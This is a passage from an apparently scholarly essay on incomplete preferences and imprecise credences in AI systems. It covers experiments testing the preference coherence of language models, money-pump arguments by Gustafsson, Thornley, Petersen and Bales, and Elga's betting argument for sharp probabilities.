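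In nearly every task, all seven models violated a condition called strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain. Under this condition, a model that picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, must pick X over Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Any agent with one utility function meets the condition if every option carries the same kind of independent noise. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when the wording and the order of the options were held constant.

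An agent with a gap can also break this condition. If someone picks plain mint over pistachio half the time, and mint with chips over plain mint every time, the condition requires them to pick mint with chips over pistachio every time, but an agent with a gap might not. However, the function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can violate the condition too, because it allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. The test therefore rules out the simplest models with one utility function, but not theirs.

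Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent orderings and draws one at random each time it answers, so its choices vary only where the orderings disagree. This is close to how Dubra and colleagues represented incomplete preferences, using sets of utility functions. A mixture of orderings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

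The number of orderings varied by model and task. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's moral choices took nearly five orderings. Gemma 4 31B's moral choices took only one, as did each of its factual tasks, but its choices about jokes took about three. Some of the variation had nothing to do with values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in population among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and forty-first in another, which looks like a factual error. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting several items together could produce the same patterns as separate orderings.

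If the mixture account is right, the safety implications depend on how often a model draws a new preference ordering. A model that drew one for every choice would behave like an agent with incomplete preferences, while a model that drew one at the start of a long task and kept to it would behave like an expected utility maximiser until the task ended. These experiments used isolated questions, so they can't show how often a model draws a new ordering.

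### Telling a gap from noise

When a model gives different answers to the same question, it might have a preferential gap, be exactly indifferent, have a preference that noise sometimes obscures, or be responding to the order of the options. Researchers often assume one of these explanations from the start. For instance, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) models choices with one utility function and two kinds of error: mistakes that are less likely the worse the option is, and occasional lapses in which every option is equally likely to be chosen. This kind of analysis will classify any preferential gap as error.

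A small-improvement test can separate the explanations if it improves both options in turn. Suppose a model picks plain mint over pistachio half the time, averaged over both orders. The experimenter then adds chocolate chips to the mint, or nuts to the pistachio, and checks that these changes matter to the model by comparing each improved flavour with its original. The explanations predict different rates:

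| Explanation | Mint with chips over pistachio | Mint with chips over mint | Pistachio with nuts over pistachio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One utility function, equal noise | e.g. 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One utility function, very noisy pistachio | about 50% | 100% | about 50% |
| Preferential gap | about 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Habit of picking the first option listed | 50% | 50% | 50% |

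Without the last column, very noisy scores for pistachio would look just like a gap. A noise model could still match the gap's predictions if the scores for the two kinds of pistachio rose and fell together. But that would amount to drawing a whole ordering at random, as in the account of Chawla and colleagues, so the two descriptions would then differ little.

Option order needs particular care. Mazeika and colleagues argue that some models express indifference by always answering "A". Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000.

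The model had clear preferences outside some range, so its answers were not just a habit. But they don't establish indifference. If the model were indifferent, an extra $10 would decide its choice. A model with a gap in its preferences from $2,000 to $6,000 would have given the same answers.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) comes closest to a proper test. The researchers took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and built a seven-step ladder around each, with every step slightly better than the one below. Models compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, and a sequence passed if the model chose the ladder statement at least as often after each improvement. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of sequences passed. The highest rate was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning enabled. But when the models compared two steps of the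 same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

These results show that a utility function can fit closely despite many small reversals. They also cast doubt on the claim that consistency grows with scale, because the mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. But the pass mark is strict, since one small dip fails a sequence that otherwise rises.

The experiment has two drawbacks as a test for gaps. First, a sequence that stays level counts as a pass, so a model with a gap could pass by choosing the ladder statement half the time at every step. An indifferent model would also pass, by switching to the ladder statement as soon as it improved. Second, Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer. A model that leaned slightly towards one option would then choose it nearly every time, which hides the random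 choices that the test for a gap depends on. Most of the recorded rates were indeed close to 0 or 100%.

Researchers could also let models decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to a set of moral dilemmas and counted how often models used them. The two answers roughly correspond to indifference and incomparability, but a model might answer "Depends" because the dilemma leaves out relevant facts or because its training encourages caution. Improving one of the actions slightly and asking again would help distinguish these cases. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a small-improvement test on language models that separates incomparability from indifference and noise.

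Some evidence suggests that reasoning moves models closer to expected utility theory. In the ladder experiment, reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Nano's pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2%. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that those that reasoned before answering complied more often. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, chose between a gamble and a sure payment almost exactly by expected value when the probabilities were explicit. If this trend continues, gaps in present models may be a poor guide to more capable ones.

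### Probability judgements and ambiguity

Language models' probability judgements are often inconsistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. One model gave 0.4000 for one range and 0.3833 for the range next to it, which sum to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 for the two combined. For each model, Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its stated probabilities. This ranged from about 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a roughly hundredfold difference, although the models' forecasting accuracy differed much less.

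A credal set could produce such answers if a different member of the committee answered each question. In the drug example, the pessimist might give a 0.3 chance of passing in one session and the optimist a 0.3 chance of failing in the next, so the two probabilities would add up to only 0.6. But ordinary noise would also produce such answers, and other evidence doesn't fit a credal set well. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, whereas beliefs in a credal set should change only in response to evidence.

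*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability. Under this law, for example, the chance of rain tomorrow must equal the average of its chances with and without a storm front, weighted by how likely the front is. The most and least coherent models differed by a factor of about 4.5. Persistent violations were specific to certain questions, didn't depend on how long a model reasoned, and tended to accompany wrong answers. This pattern looks more like mistaken beliefs about particular subjects than a considered refusal to settle on a single probability.

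Choices under ambiguity provide better evidence of imprecise credences. Tak and colleagues offered models two bets with the same prize, one with a known 50% chance of winning and one that depended on an unknown mixture. They report that the models almost always chose the known chance, a pattern called ambiguity aversion. An agent that treated the unknown mixture as a 50% chance would have been indifferent between the bets.

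A single pessimistic credence of 0.4 in winning the unknown bet would also explain this choice. We could rule that out if the agent still avoided the unknown mixture when the winning colour changed, because one probability function can't put both colours below 50%. Language models have also been trained on many discussions of Ellsberg's urn, and may have learned the usual human answer. If the aversion does reflect a credal set, it suggests that the model's decision rule is maximin expected utility. Under Bewley's unanimity rule, the model would have no preference between the two bets, and without a status quo it would have no reason to favour the known chance so consistently. A maximin agent ranks every pair of bets, so even good evidence of imprecise credences here would not be evidence of preferential gaps.

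## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

The coherence argument requires some series of trades that would leave an agent with preferential gaps worse off than it needed to be. Such a series is easy to find and takes only two trades, but it is disputed whether a capable agent would ever make both.

### The two-trade pump

The ice cream eater holds a scoop of mint with chocolate chips. A vendor will offer to swap it for pistachio and, if the eater agrees, will then offer to swap the pistachio for plain mint. The eater knows this in advance. They have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint, so they may accept both swaps. They would then end up with plain mint when they could have kept the mint with chips, which they prefer to plain mint.

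In symbols, $A$ is the original option, $A^-$ is a slightly worse version of it, and $B$ is the option on the other side of the gap. The agent's preferences are

$$A \succ A^-, \qquad A \parallel B, \qquad A^- \parallel B,$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to" and $\parallel$ marks a gap. The trades go from $A$ to $B$ to $A^-$. An agent that was indifferent between $A$ and $B$ would not complete them, because it would prefer $B$ to $A^-$ and refuse the second trade. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), which discusses this pump and several harder ones, Gustafsson points out that a gap would do no harm if any small worsening closed it.

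These preferences don't force the eater to lose the chips, though. If the eater tosses a coin over each offer, they keep the mint with chips half the time, end up with pistachio a quarter of the time, and lose the chips a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky's pizza eater, by contrast, preferred the new slice at every swap. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with every step, and this one is non-forcing. The pump is also a poor way to make money, because the vendor may end up having only traded pistachio for mint with chips.

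The difference between "may lose" and "must lose" shrinks if the vendor can keep making offers. Suppose every swap, in either direction, costs the eater a penny, and a penny never creates a preference between the flavours. An eater who tosses a coin over each offer and forgets the earlier ones will pay a penny for every two offers on average, and the vendor can continue until the eater's money runs out. Gustafsson considers only pumps in which the agent knows the whole series of offers beforehand, because losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality. Still, being open to this kind of loss would be a weakness in an AI system. The weakness comes from choosing at random and keeping no record, as well as from the gap in the system's preferences, so the system could fix it by changing how it chooses, without changing its preferences.

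### A pump that forces the loss

The obvious precaution is to refuse the first swap. Accepting it can't get the eater anything they prefer to mint with chips, and it might get them something worse.

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this precaution. Accepting both swaps is irrational, because the eater knowingly gives up the chips for nothing. If the eater's preferences and credences are rational, at least one of the swaps must be irrational. The second isn't, because by then the mint with chips has gone and the eater has no preference between the remaining flavours, so the first must be. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the eater would refuse the second.

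His claim about the second choice relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on options it has already passed up.

A cautious eater is safe from the two-trade pump, so Gustafsson designs another that exploits that caution. The eater again holds mint with chips and knows that up to four offers are coming. Accepting any of them ends the bargaining, and refusing all four lets the eater keep the mint with chips for free. A difference of a few pence never gives the eater a preference between mint with chips and pistachio.

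| Offer | If the eater accepts | If the eater refuses | What a cautious eater does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mint with chips, for a 1p fee | Offer 2 | Accepts |
| 2 | Mint with chips, for a 2p fee | Offer 3 | Either |
| 3 | Pistachio, free | Offer 4 | Accepts |
| 4 | Pistachio, for a 1p fee | Mint with chips, free | Either |

The eater reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 they have no preference between pistachio for a penny and free mint with chips, so they might choose either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore lead them to pay a penny for pistachio they could have had free, and couldn't lead to anything they prefer to free pistachio. Caution requires them to accept. Offer 2 is then effectively a choice between mint with chips for 2p and free pistachio, and they might again choose either. So refusing offer 1 could lead them to pay 2p for the mint with chips, and couldn't lead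 to anything they prefer to having it for 1p. Caution therefore requires them to pay a penny at offer 1 for a scoop they already had.

This pump is forcing for any agent that follows the cautious principle. Gustafsson adds that if the agent's preferences are robust to small changes in money, an exploiter could extend the scheme backwards, so the agent starts by paying a large sum to avoid a long run of such offers.

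The scheme attaches fees to both flavours, so the argument must also assume that a gap which survives a small worsening on one side survives a small worsening on the other. Gustafsson argues that if an agent is too perplexed to be moved by a small loss on one side, the same should hold on the other. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if any possible situation, however unlikely, would force the agent to act irrationally, because rationality should not depend on luck. That assumption may be reasonable for a theory of rationality, but it does not help predict how an AI system will behave, because a system loses nothing in situations it never encounters.

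The cautious principle is the hardest part to accept. The eater pays a penny for protection against their own later choices, which they control. If they know they would refuse offer 4, they can refuse everything and keep their scoop. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain it will follow such a tie-breaking rule. He replies that his argument for caution makes no assumption about the agent's credences, so this certainty doesn't weaken it. To reject his conclusion, one would have to hold that departing from the rule later would be irrational, which contradicts Decision-Tree Separability. The case for completeness therefore depends on whether an agent may let options it has passed up affect what it does next.

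### Thornley's reply

The first premise of the coherence argument is that agents which don't behave as expected utility maximisers are liable to avoidable losses. Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem don't involve trades or losses, so neither can show that violating an axiom leads to a loss. Other theorems do cover betting losses, but they concern an agent's credences and don't constrain its preferences between outcomes.

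The Wald theorem that Yudkowsky cited comes closest. One policy beats another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Wald showed, roughly, that the policies no other policy beats are the ones that maximise expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances. But his theorem assumes completeness, because it applies only to an agent that can already rank the results of its policies.

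More modest results are provable. For example, an agent can't have circular preferences if it has a definite price for every possible swap and no series of swaps can drain its money. But an agent with a definite price for every swap already has complete preferences. Completeness is the assumption in dispute, so leaving it out of a summary matters, although some critics thought Thornley was quibbling because plain-English summaries of theorems often omit assumptions.

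Without a theorem, the first premise has to rest on money-pump arguments, and these depend on completeness more than they first appear to. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness. He uses it to rule out an agent who finds $X$ at least as good as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as good as $Z$, but has a gap between $X$ and $Z$. If his money pump for completeness fails, so does this argument for transitivity. His argument against circular preferences doesn't assume completeness, so it would still stand.

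Thornley then proposed that agents with gaps should never choose an option if they have already turned down one they prefer to it. This policy generalises the ice cream eater's plan never to swap their pistachio for plain mint after giving up mint with chips. It blocks the two-trade pump, but the gap remains, because the eater would still be willing to take either pistachio or plain mint if mint with chips had never been available.

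The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent choose an option it liked less than another. Thornley showed that this can't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it takes its own later choices into account. Suppose the agent turns down $X$ and later has to choose between $Y$ and $Z$. Since it looked ahead, at least one of these must be no worse than $X$, or it would have taken $X$. Now suppose the policy forbids $Y$ because $Y$ is worse than $X$. The agent would be acting against its preferences only if it preferred $Y$ to $Z$. But then, by transitivity, $Z$ would also be worse than $X$, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken $X$.

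Taken literally, the policy can forbid every available option after a surprise. Suppose the eater swaps their mint with chips for pistachio and immediately drops the pistachio, and the vendor has only plain mint left. The eater can now have plain mint or no ice cream, and the policy forbids both because each is worse than the mint with chips they gave up.

### Petersen's rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023), Petersen gives a more careful rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It has two steps:

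1. Find the plans that are acceptable now. A plan is unacceptable if the agent prefers another available plan to it, or if it is exactly as good as a plan that the agent has already eliminated. (If preferences are transitive, the second condition changes nothing.)
2. If several plans are acceptable now, drop those that were worse than an alternative when the agent considered its plans earlier.

At the start of the two-trade pump, the eater can plan to end up with mint with chips, pistachio or plain mint. They prefer mint with chips to plain mint, so only the plans ending in mint with chips or pistachio are acceptable. After they swap for pistachio, both pistachio and plain mint pass step 1, because there is a gap between them. Step 2 then removes plain mint, which was already unacceptable at the start. Step 2 only chooses among options that pass step 1, so in the dropped scoop case the eater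 still takes plain mint, which they prefer to nothing.

The rule also blocks Gustafsson's four-offer pump. Each outcome with a fee is worse than a free version of the same flavour, so the only acceptable plans end in free mint with chips or free pistachio. The eater refuses offers 1 and 2, then either accepts the pistachio at offer 3 or refuses both remaining offers, and pays nothing in either case.

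Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it is immune to forcing and non-forcing pumps alike. His results cover several ways of choosing over time:

| How the agent chooses | What protects it |
|---|---|
| It takes each choice separately, without looking ahead | Step 1 alone blocks forcing pumps, if there is no uncertainty |
| It picks an acceptable plan and reconsiders at every step | The full rule blocks all pumps, under certainty and in a broad class of uncertain cases |
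| It predicts its later choices and reasons backwards | The full rule blocks all pumps, with or without uncertainty |
| It makes a plan and keeps to it | Keeping to an acceptable plan is enough |

The uncertain cases in the second row are those where the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The third row has no such restriction. Petersen also proves that an agent that reasons backwards using only step 1 can still suffer avoidable losses, so the agent's record of earlier comparisons helps prevent such losses.

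These proofs are about idealised agents. Petersen assumes that the agent faces a finite series of choices, and that its preferences stay the same and contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The agent also has precise credences, so the theorems leave open whether imprecise credences would themselves cause losses.

Uncertainty makes the planning more demanding. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two menus the eater receives. On heads, they choose between plain mint and pistachio. On tails, they choose between mint with chips and pistachio in a slightly stale cone. As before, two utility functions describe their preferences, and the stale-cone pistachio scores 2.5 under $u_1$ and 0.5 under $u_2$. There are four possible plans:

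| On heads | On tails | Expected $u_1$ | Expected $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mint | Mint with chips | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Pistachio | Mint with chips | 2.5 | 2 |
| Pistachio | Pistachio in a stale cone | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Plain mint | Pistachio in a stale cone | 1.75 | 1.25 |

The last plan is worse than the second under both functions, even though the eater has a gap between the two flavours on each menu. If they toss a coin whenever they face a gap, they follow the bad plan a quarter of the time. To avoid it, they have to settle on one of the other plans before they know which menu is coming, or at least choose as if they had. An agent can therefore keep its gaps and avoid losses under uncertainty, but only if its arbitrary choices are coordinated across situations, including ones that never arise. Petersen also considers whether an agent that plans this thoroughly has in effect completed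 its preferences.

### Should past options count?

Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule both violate Decision-Tree Separability. Suppose two people with the same preferences each hold a scoop of pistachio, and a vendor offers both of them plain mint. The first person gave up mint with chips earlier, while the second was never offered it. Thornley's policy lets only the second person accept, although both now have the same options. Gustafsson regards the lost scoop as a sunk cost, which can't be recovered and so should not affect what anyone does now.

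A defender might reply that the two people don't really have the same options, because both could end up with plain mint but only one would have passed up something better. Gustafsson answers that redescribing outcomes this freely would excuse any behaviour, including circular trading. He treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and he denies that it can be here.

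Another reply is more convincing. The person who gave up mint with chips has no preference between pistachio and plain mint, and few people would call it irrational to choose by tossing a coin. Considering their past choices is just another way to choose, and unlike a coin toss, it keeps them from losing the chips. A person who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket is different because they would prefer to leave.

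This also separates Thornley's policy from the more demanding forms of resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and keeps to it. The person in Yudkowsky's example pays a penny to set a switch to the $5 million gamble, then another to move it back once the game continues. A resolute person would save the second penny by leaving the switch alone, but would then have to take the gamble while preferring the sure $1 million. An agent following Thornley's policy never has to override a preference in this way, so objections to doing so don't apply to the policy.

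Psychologists have also begun to question whether attention to the past is always a mistake. *Choices without preferences* (2025) develops an account of rational choice without completeness, which it treats as neither rationally compelling nor psychologically plausible. The account bears on several habits that researchers usually class as anomalies, including the sunk cost effect and the tendency to stick with the status quo. If people often lack a preference, some of these habits may be sensible ways of coping with that.

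Even if Gustafsson is right that rationality requires complete preferences, the coherence argument needs a further reason to predict that capable AI systems will have them. Thornley answers that, for an artificial agent, it matters only whether the agent can take past options into account when choosing. It clearly can, since a programmer could write such a policy in a few lines. The policy doesn't leave the agent worse off by its own preferences, and it prevents the losses that were supposed to push the agent towards completeness. The agent could avoid those losses either by adopting the policy or by completing its preferences, and the money pump gives no reason to expect one over the other.

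However, an agent following Thornley's policy has to remember what it turned down, or at least what it planned, whereas an agent with complete, transitive and stable preferences can avoid these pumps without remembering anything. This could matter for language models that begin each conversation afresh. A vendor could offer such a model pistachio in one conversation and plain mint in the next, and the model would have no record of having held anything better. A log of past transactions would solve the problem, but someone would have to supply it and the model would have to use it. So if training rewards avoiding losses in settings where the agent has little memory, complete preferences may be the easier solution to learn.

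### What immunity is worth to an AI

Bales suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds when the aim is to model AI behaviour, though he doesn't develop the point. He rejects the coherence argument for other reasons, one of which is that there is no true money pump against agents that violate continuity. Consider an agent that prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, but would always take a sure $Y$ over a gamble on $X$ that carried any risk of $Z$. Such an agent would give up a penny to remove a 10% risk of $Z$, and the same penny to remove a 0.01% risk or an even smaller one. These trades aren't a guaranteed loss, though they may look foolish, because the agent gets some protection for its penny. An AI system that assigned infinite disvalue to some outcome might behave this way without being easy to exploit.

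Bales mainly disputes the second premise, that capable agents will not accept avoidable losses. An agent that is open to a money pump loses something only if it meets one. Usually that takes an exploiter who knows the agent's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the right goods to offer. If an AI system has odd preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Unlucky events could lead the system through the same series of choices without an exploiter, but this would give it a reason to fix only the weaknesses that such events are likely to expose.

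Complete preferences also wouldn't protect a system from most of the ways people take advantage of each other. Fraudsters rely on false information, skilled investors on knowing more than the people they trade with, and powerful states on threats. These methods all work on a perfect expected utility maximiser, so an adversary who couldn't money-pump a system could use one of them instead.

Making a system immune to money pumps also has drawbacks. It takes developers' effort that could have gone into, say, improving the system's understanding of financial markets, which might protect it from larger losses. Satisfying the axioms, even approximately, also takes computation. And an AI system that is helping to train its successor may prefer not to make the successor's preferences satisfy the axioms. If the original system has circular preferences, a successor without the circle must lack one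 of them, and might then pay to swap what it has for something the original system considers worse.

Bales offers companies as evidence that successful agents can live with such weaknesses. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards vote by majority despite fierce competition, presumably because such exploitation is rare or because voting has other advantages. The comparison is suggestive, but boards have rules and officers that limit how often a question can come back for another vote, and an automated trading agent might have no such limits.

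Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity to money pumps probably outweigh the benefits. He still expects some pressure towards expected utility maximisation, strongest in situations that a system is likely to face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This weaker claim is much easier to defend than the original premise, and it is compatible with an AI system keeping gaps in its preferences that nobody could profitably exploit.

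The balance may be different for AI systems than for people or companies, because an adversary with a copy of a system, or access to its code, could search for profitable trades before approaching the original. Bales raises this possibility without settling it. A negotiating agent that thousands of other agents can easily query would face something close to the vendor who never stops asking. Its developers would then have good reason to stop it from choosing at random with no memory of what it had given up. They could either give it a record of past offers or train it to rank every option.

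## Betting losses and imprecise credences

Petersen's theorems assume precise credences, so they don't cover an agent whose preferences are incomplete because its credences are imprecise. The trades most likely to harm such an agent are bets. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) devised the best-known test using such bets and concluded that a perfectly rational agent always has precise credences.

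### Elga's two bets

Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. An agent's credence that the next object will be toothpaste might then be a range, such as 0.1 to 0.8.

Let H be an uncertain claim of this sort, and $p$ its probability. A bookmaker offers an agent two bets on H, one right after the other. The agent values every dollar equally, knows both offers in advance, and learns nothing about H between the bets.

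| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | $15 - 25p$ |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | $25p - 10$ |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | $5$ |

An agent with a precise credence accepts A if $p$ is below 0.6 and B if $p$ is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so the agent never refuses both bets. For an agent whose range is 0.1 to 0.8, the expected profit runs from −$5 to $12.50 on A and from −$7.50 to $10 on B. Because both ranges include losses and gains, maximality and E-admissibility let the agent refuse either bet when it considers that bet alone. It may therefore refuse both and get nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed it $5.

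Elga finds it plain that a perfectly rational agent wouldn't refuse both bets, and says he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees. Some do, including the philosopher Isaac Levi, who proposed a form of E-admissibility and accepted that a rational agent might refuse both.

An agent that refuses both bets neither gains nor loses money. The classic betting argument against inconsistent credences uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the agent money whatever happens. No Dutch book works against an agent that accepts a bet only when it has a positive expected profit under every probability function in the agent's credal set. The accepted bets together would then also have a positive expected profit under each function, which is impossible if they are certain to lose money.

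An agent that settles gaps in its preferences by tossing coins is less safe. Suppose the bookmaker reverses the bets, so that the agent would win $10 or lose $15 on one, with the outcomes swapped on the other. Each reversed bet has positive expected value under some function in the set, so maximality permits the agent to accept both. If it did, it would lose $5 for certain. An agent with Bewley's inertia, whose status quo is not betting, would refuse all four bets. It would miss the $5 gain from the original pair but avoid the $5 loss from the reversed pair.

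Under the coherence argument, both results are avoidable losses, because the agent ends up with less than it could have had. But an exploiter earns nothing from bets that the agent refuses, so adversaries put little pressure on the agent to stop refusing them. Training might put more pressure on the agent, because a process that rewards profit favours gaining $5 over gaining nothing, just as it favours gaining nothing over losing $5.

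### Ways to avoid refusing both

One solution is for the agent to look ahead and use a rule that ranks every option, such as maximin. Elga first wrote that a maximin agent could refuse both bets, but he withdrew this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012). Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains why the agent would accept both. If it had accepted A, it would accept B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while A alone has a worst-case expected profit of −$5. If it had refused A, it would refuse B too, because B alone has a worst-case expected profit of −$7.50. The agent can foresee this, so it treats the first offer as a choice between $5 and nothing, and accepts.

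The drawback is that the agent must use maximin, or another rule that settles the later choice in advance. Maximin violates independence, and Elga notes that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Maximality and E-admissibility don't settle the later choice in advance. An agent using either rule might accept A and still refuse B, because A alone has an expected profit of $12.50 at the bottom of the agent's credence range.

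Mahtani argues that imprecise credences make betting behaviour unstable, which would undermine any solution that relies on the agent predicting its own choices. This problem is less serious for software that applies a fixed rule to a stored credal set, because it can calculate its later choices in advance.

An agent can also treat the two offers as a single choice between four plans: accept A only, B only, both or neither. Every function in the set ranks "both" above "neither", so the agent rules out "neither". But if it chooses "B only" and refuses A, it still has a preferential gap between accepting and refusing B when the second offer comes. It could then refuse B too and end up with "neither", unless something makes it keep to its plan.

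Elga considers whether refusing A could narrow the agent's range to 0.6–0.8, which would make it accept B. He objects that this changes the agent's beliefs without any new evidence. Someone unsure about rain could become confident of it by choosing to put on a poncho. An AI system that updated this way would form beliefs from its own arbitrary choices and then act on those beliefs with unwarranted confidence.

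The agent could instead keep its beliefs and follow its plan, or judge the whole sequence of refusals irrational even though each refusal is permissible. Elga answers both with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is considering B, and in another she is offered only B. Accepting B has the same consequences in both situations, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept it in only one of them. He also thinks a rule against breaking plans is implausible if Sally doesn't mind breaking them, and compares it to a rule against breaking mirrors.

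This is the same dispute as the one over whether the ice cream eater may consider the scoop they gave up, and it can be given the same reply. Sally can follow her plan without ever choosing something she likes less. Following it also gives her a chance to win $15 without ruling out anything she prefers, so it is hard to see why she should ignore the plan.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also defend imprecise credences against Elga. They argue that his assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. This defence applies only to an agent that either has a rule settling the second choice in advance or lets its first choice influence the second.

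Thornley's policy requires memory because it lets earlier choices influence later ones. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that an agent with precise credences can forget its past decisions and still avoid a Dutch book. Likewise, an agent with a precise credence of 0.7 will accept Elga's bet B whether or not it remembers refusing A. Two copies of an AI system with imprecise credences, one offered A and the other B, could both refuse and so miss the $5 unless they shared a record of their choices.

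Peden and colleagues also cite a challenge from the economist Peter Hammond. An agent that cares about its past choices could have preferences over combinations of past and present choices, and Hammond has further arguments that lead from there towards precise credences. Anyone who defends imprecise credences by appealing to plans or sequences of choices needs to say which step they reject.

### The complete class theorem

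People who think credences should be precise often cite the complete class theorem, the Wald theorem that Yudkowsky cited. It concerns policies, or decision rules, which specify what an agent will do after each possible observation. The theorem takes as given a single utility function and the probability of each observation in each state of the world. A rule is undominated if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If there are finitely many states and the agent may randomise between rules, every undominated rule maximises expected utility for some prior, meaning a probability function over the states before any observation. With infinitely many states, and under further conditions, an undominated rule may be only a limit of such rules.

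Elga's bets show how this works. Each plan is a point whose coordinates are its profit if H is true and its profit if H is false. "Neither" is at (0, 0), "A only" at (−10, 15), "B only" at (15, −10) and "both" at (5, 5). Randomising between plans fills in the shape between these points. An undominated plan lies on the shape's upper-right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of H and not-H, and scaling the weights to add up to 1 turns them into a prior. If $p$ is the probability of H, "A only" is best for any $p$ up to 0.4, "both" from 0.4 to 0.6, and "B only" from 0.6 upwards, while "neither" is never best.

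The theorem guarantees that some prior fits the agent's undominated rule in each decision problem, but the prior can differ between problems. If the agent only ever receives offer A, refusing it fits any prior of 0.6 or more. If it only ever receives offer B, refusing it fits any prior of 0.4 or less. Each refusal is undominated in its own problem, but no single prior fits both. Refusing both is dominated only when the agent faces both offers and the profits add up, because the two offers then form one larger problem.

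A defender of precise credences could treat the agent's whole life as one decision problem, so that a single prior would have to fit everything it does. But an agent with a credal set can meet this condition by choosing any undominated policy for its whole life. The agent need not store, consult or endorse the matching prior, and someone who knew the credal set couldn't work out in advance which prior would fit. The theorem therefore supports predictions that hold for every prior, but not predictions that depend on a particular one. Real agents also can't compare policies for their whole lives, so they divide their decisions into smaller problems and may sometimes miss a sure gain as a result.

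### Learning from evidence

Since an agent with a credal set updates each function separately, its range may never narrow if some of the functions barely respond to evidence. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. The standard example is a coin of unknown bias. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes a family of functions that learn from coin tosses. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, such a function gives the next toss a probability of heads of

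$$\frac{\gamma\lambda + h}{\lambda + n}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the initial credence in heads, and $\lambda$ determines how slowly the credence changes as tosses are observed. It is as if $\lambda$ tosses had already been observed, with a proportion $\gamma$ of them landing heads.

Suppose the coin lands heads 90 times out of 100. A function with $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 2$ then gives heads a probability of 0.88. With the same $\gamma$ but a $\lambda$ of one million, the probability is still about 0.01. However long the tosses continue, some function with a larger $\lambda$ will have hardly changed. So if the agent's credal set contains every function in the family, its probabilities for heads will always span the full range between 0 and 1.

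Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that this problem affects almost all of an agent's beliefs if its credal set must include every function compatible with its evidence. The agent can avoid the problem only if the choice of its initial set is largely subjective, but the usual reason for having imprecise credences is to avoid such choices.

Bradley argues that a large class of credal sets avoids inertia. One way to avoid it is to limit $\lambda$. If no function has a $\lambda$ above 10, those 100 tosses narrow the range from between 0 and 1 to about 0.82 to 0.91. This solves the practical problem, but Vallinder's objection still has some force because nothing in the evidence favours a limit of 10 over a limit of 20.

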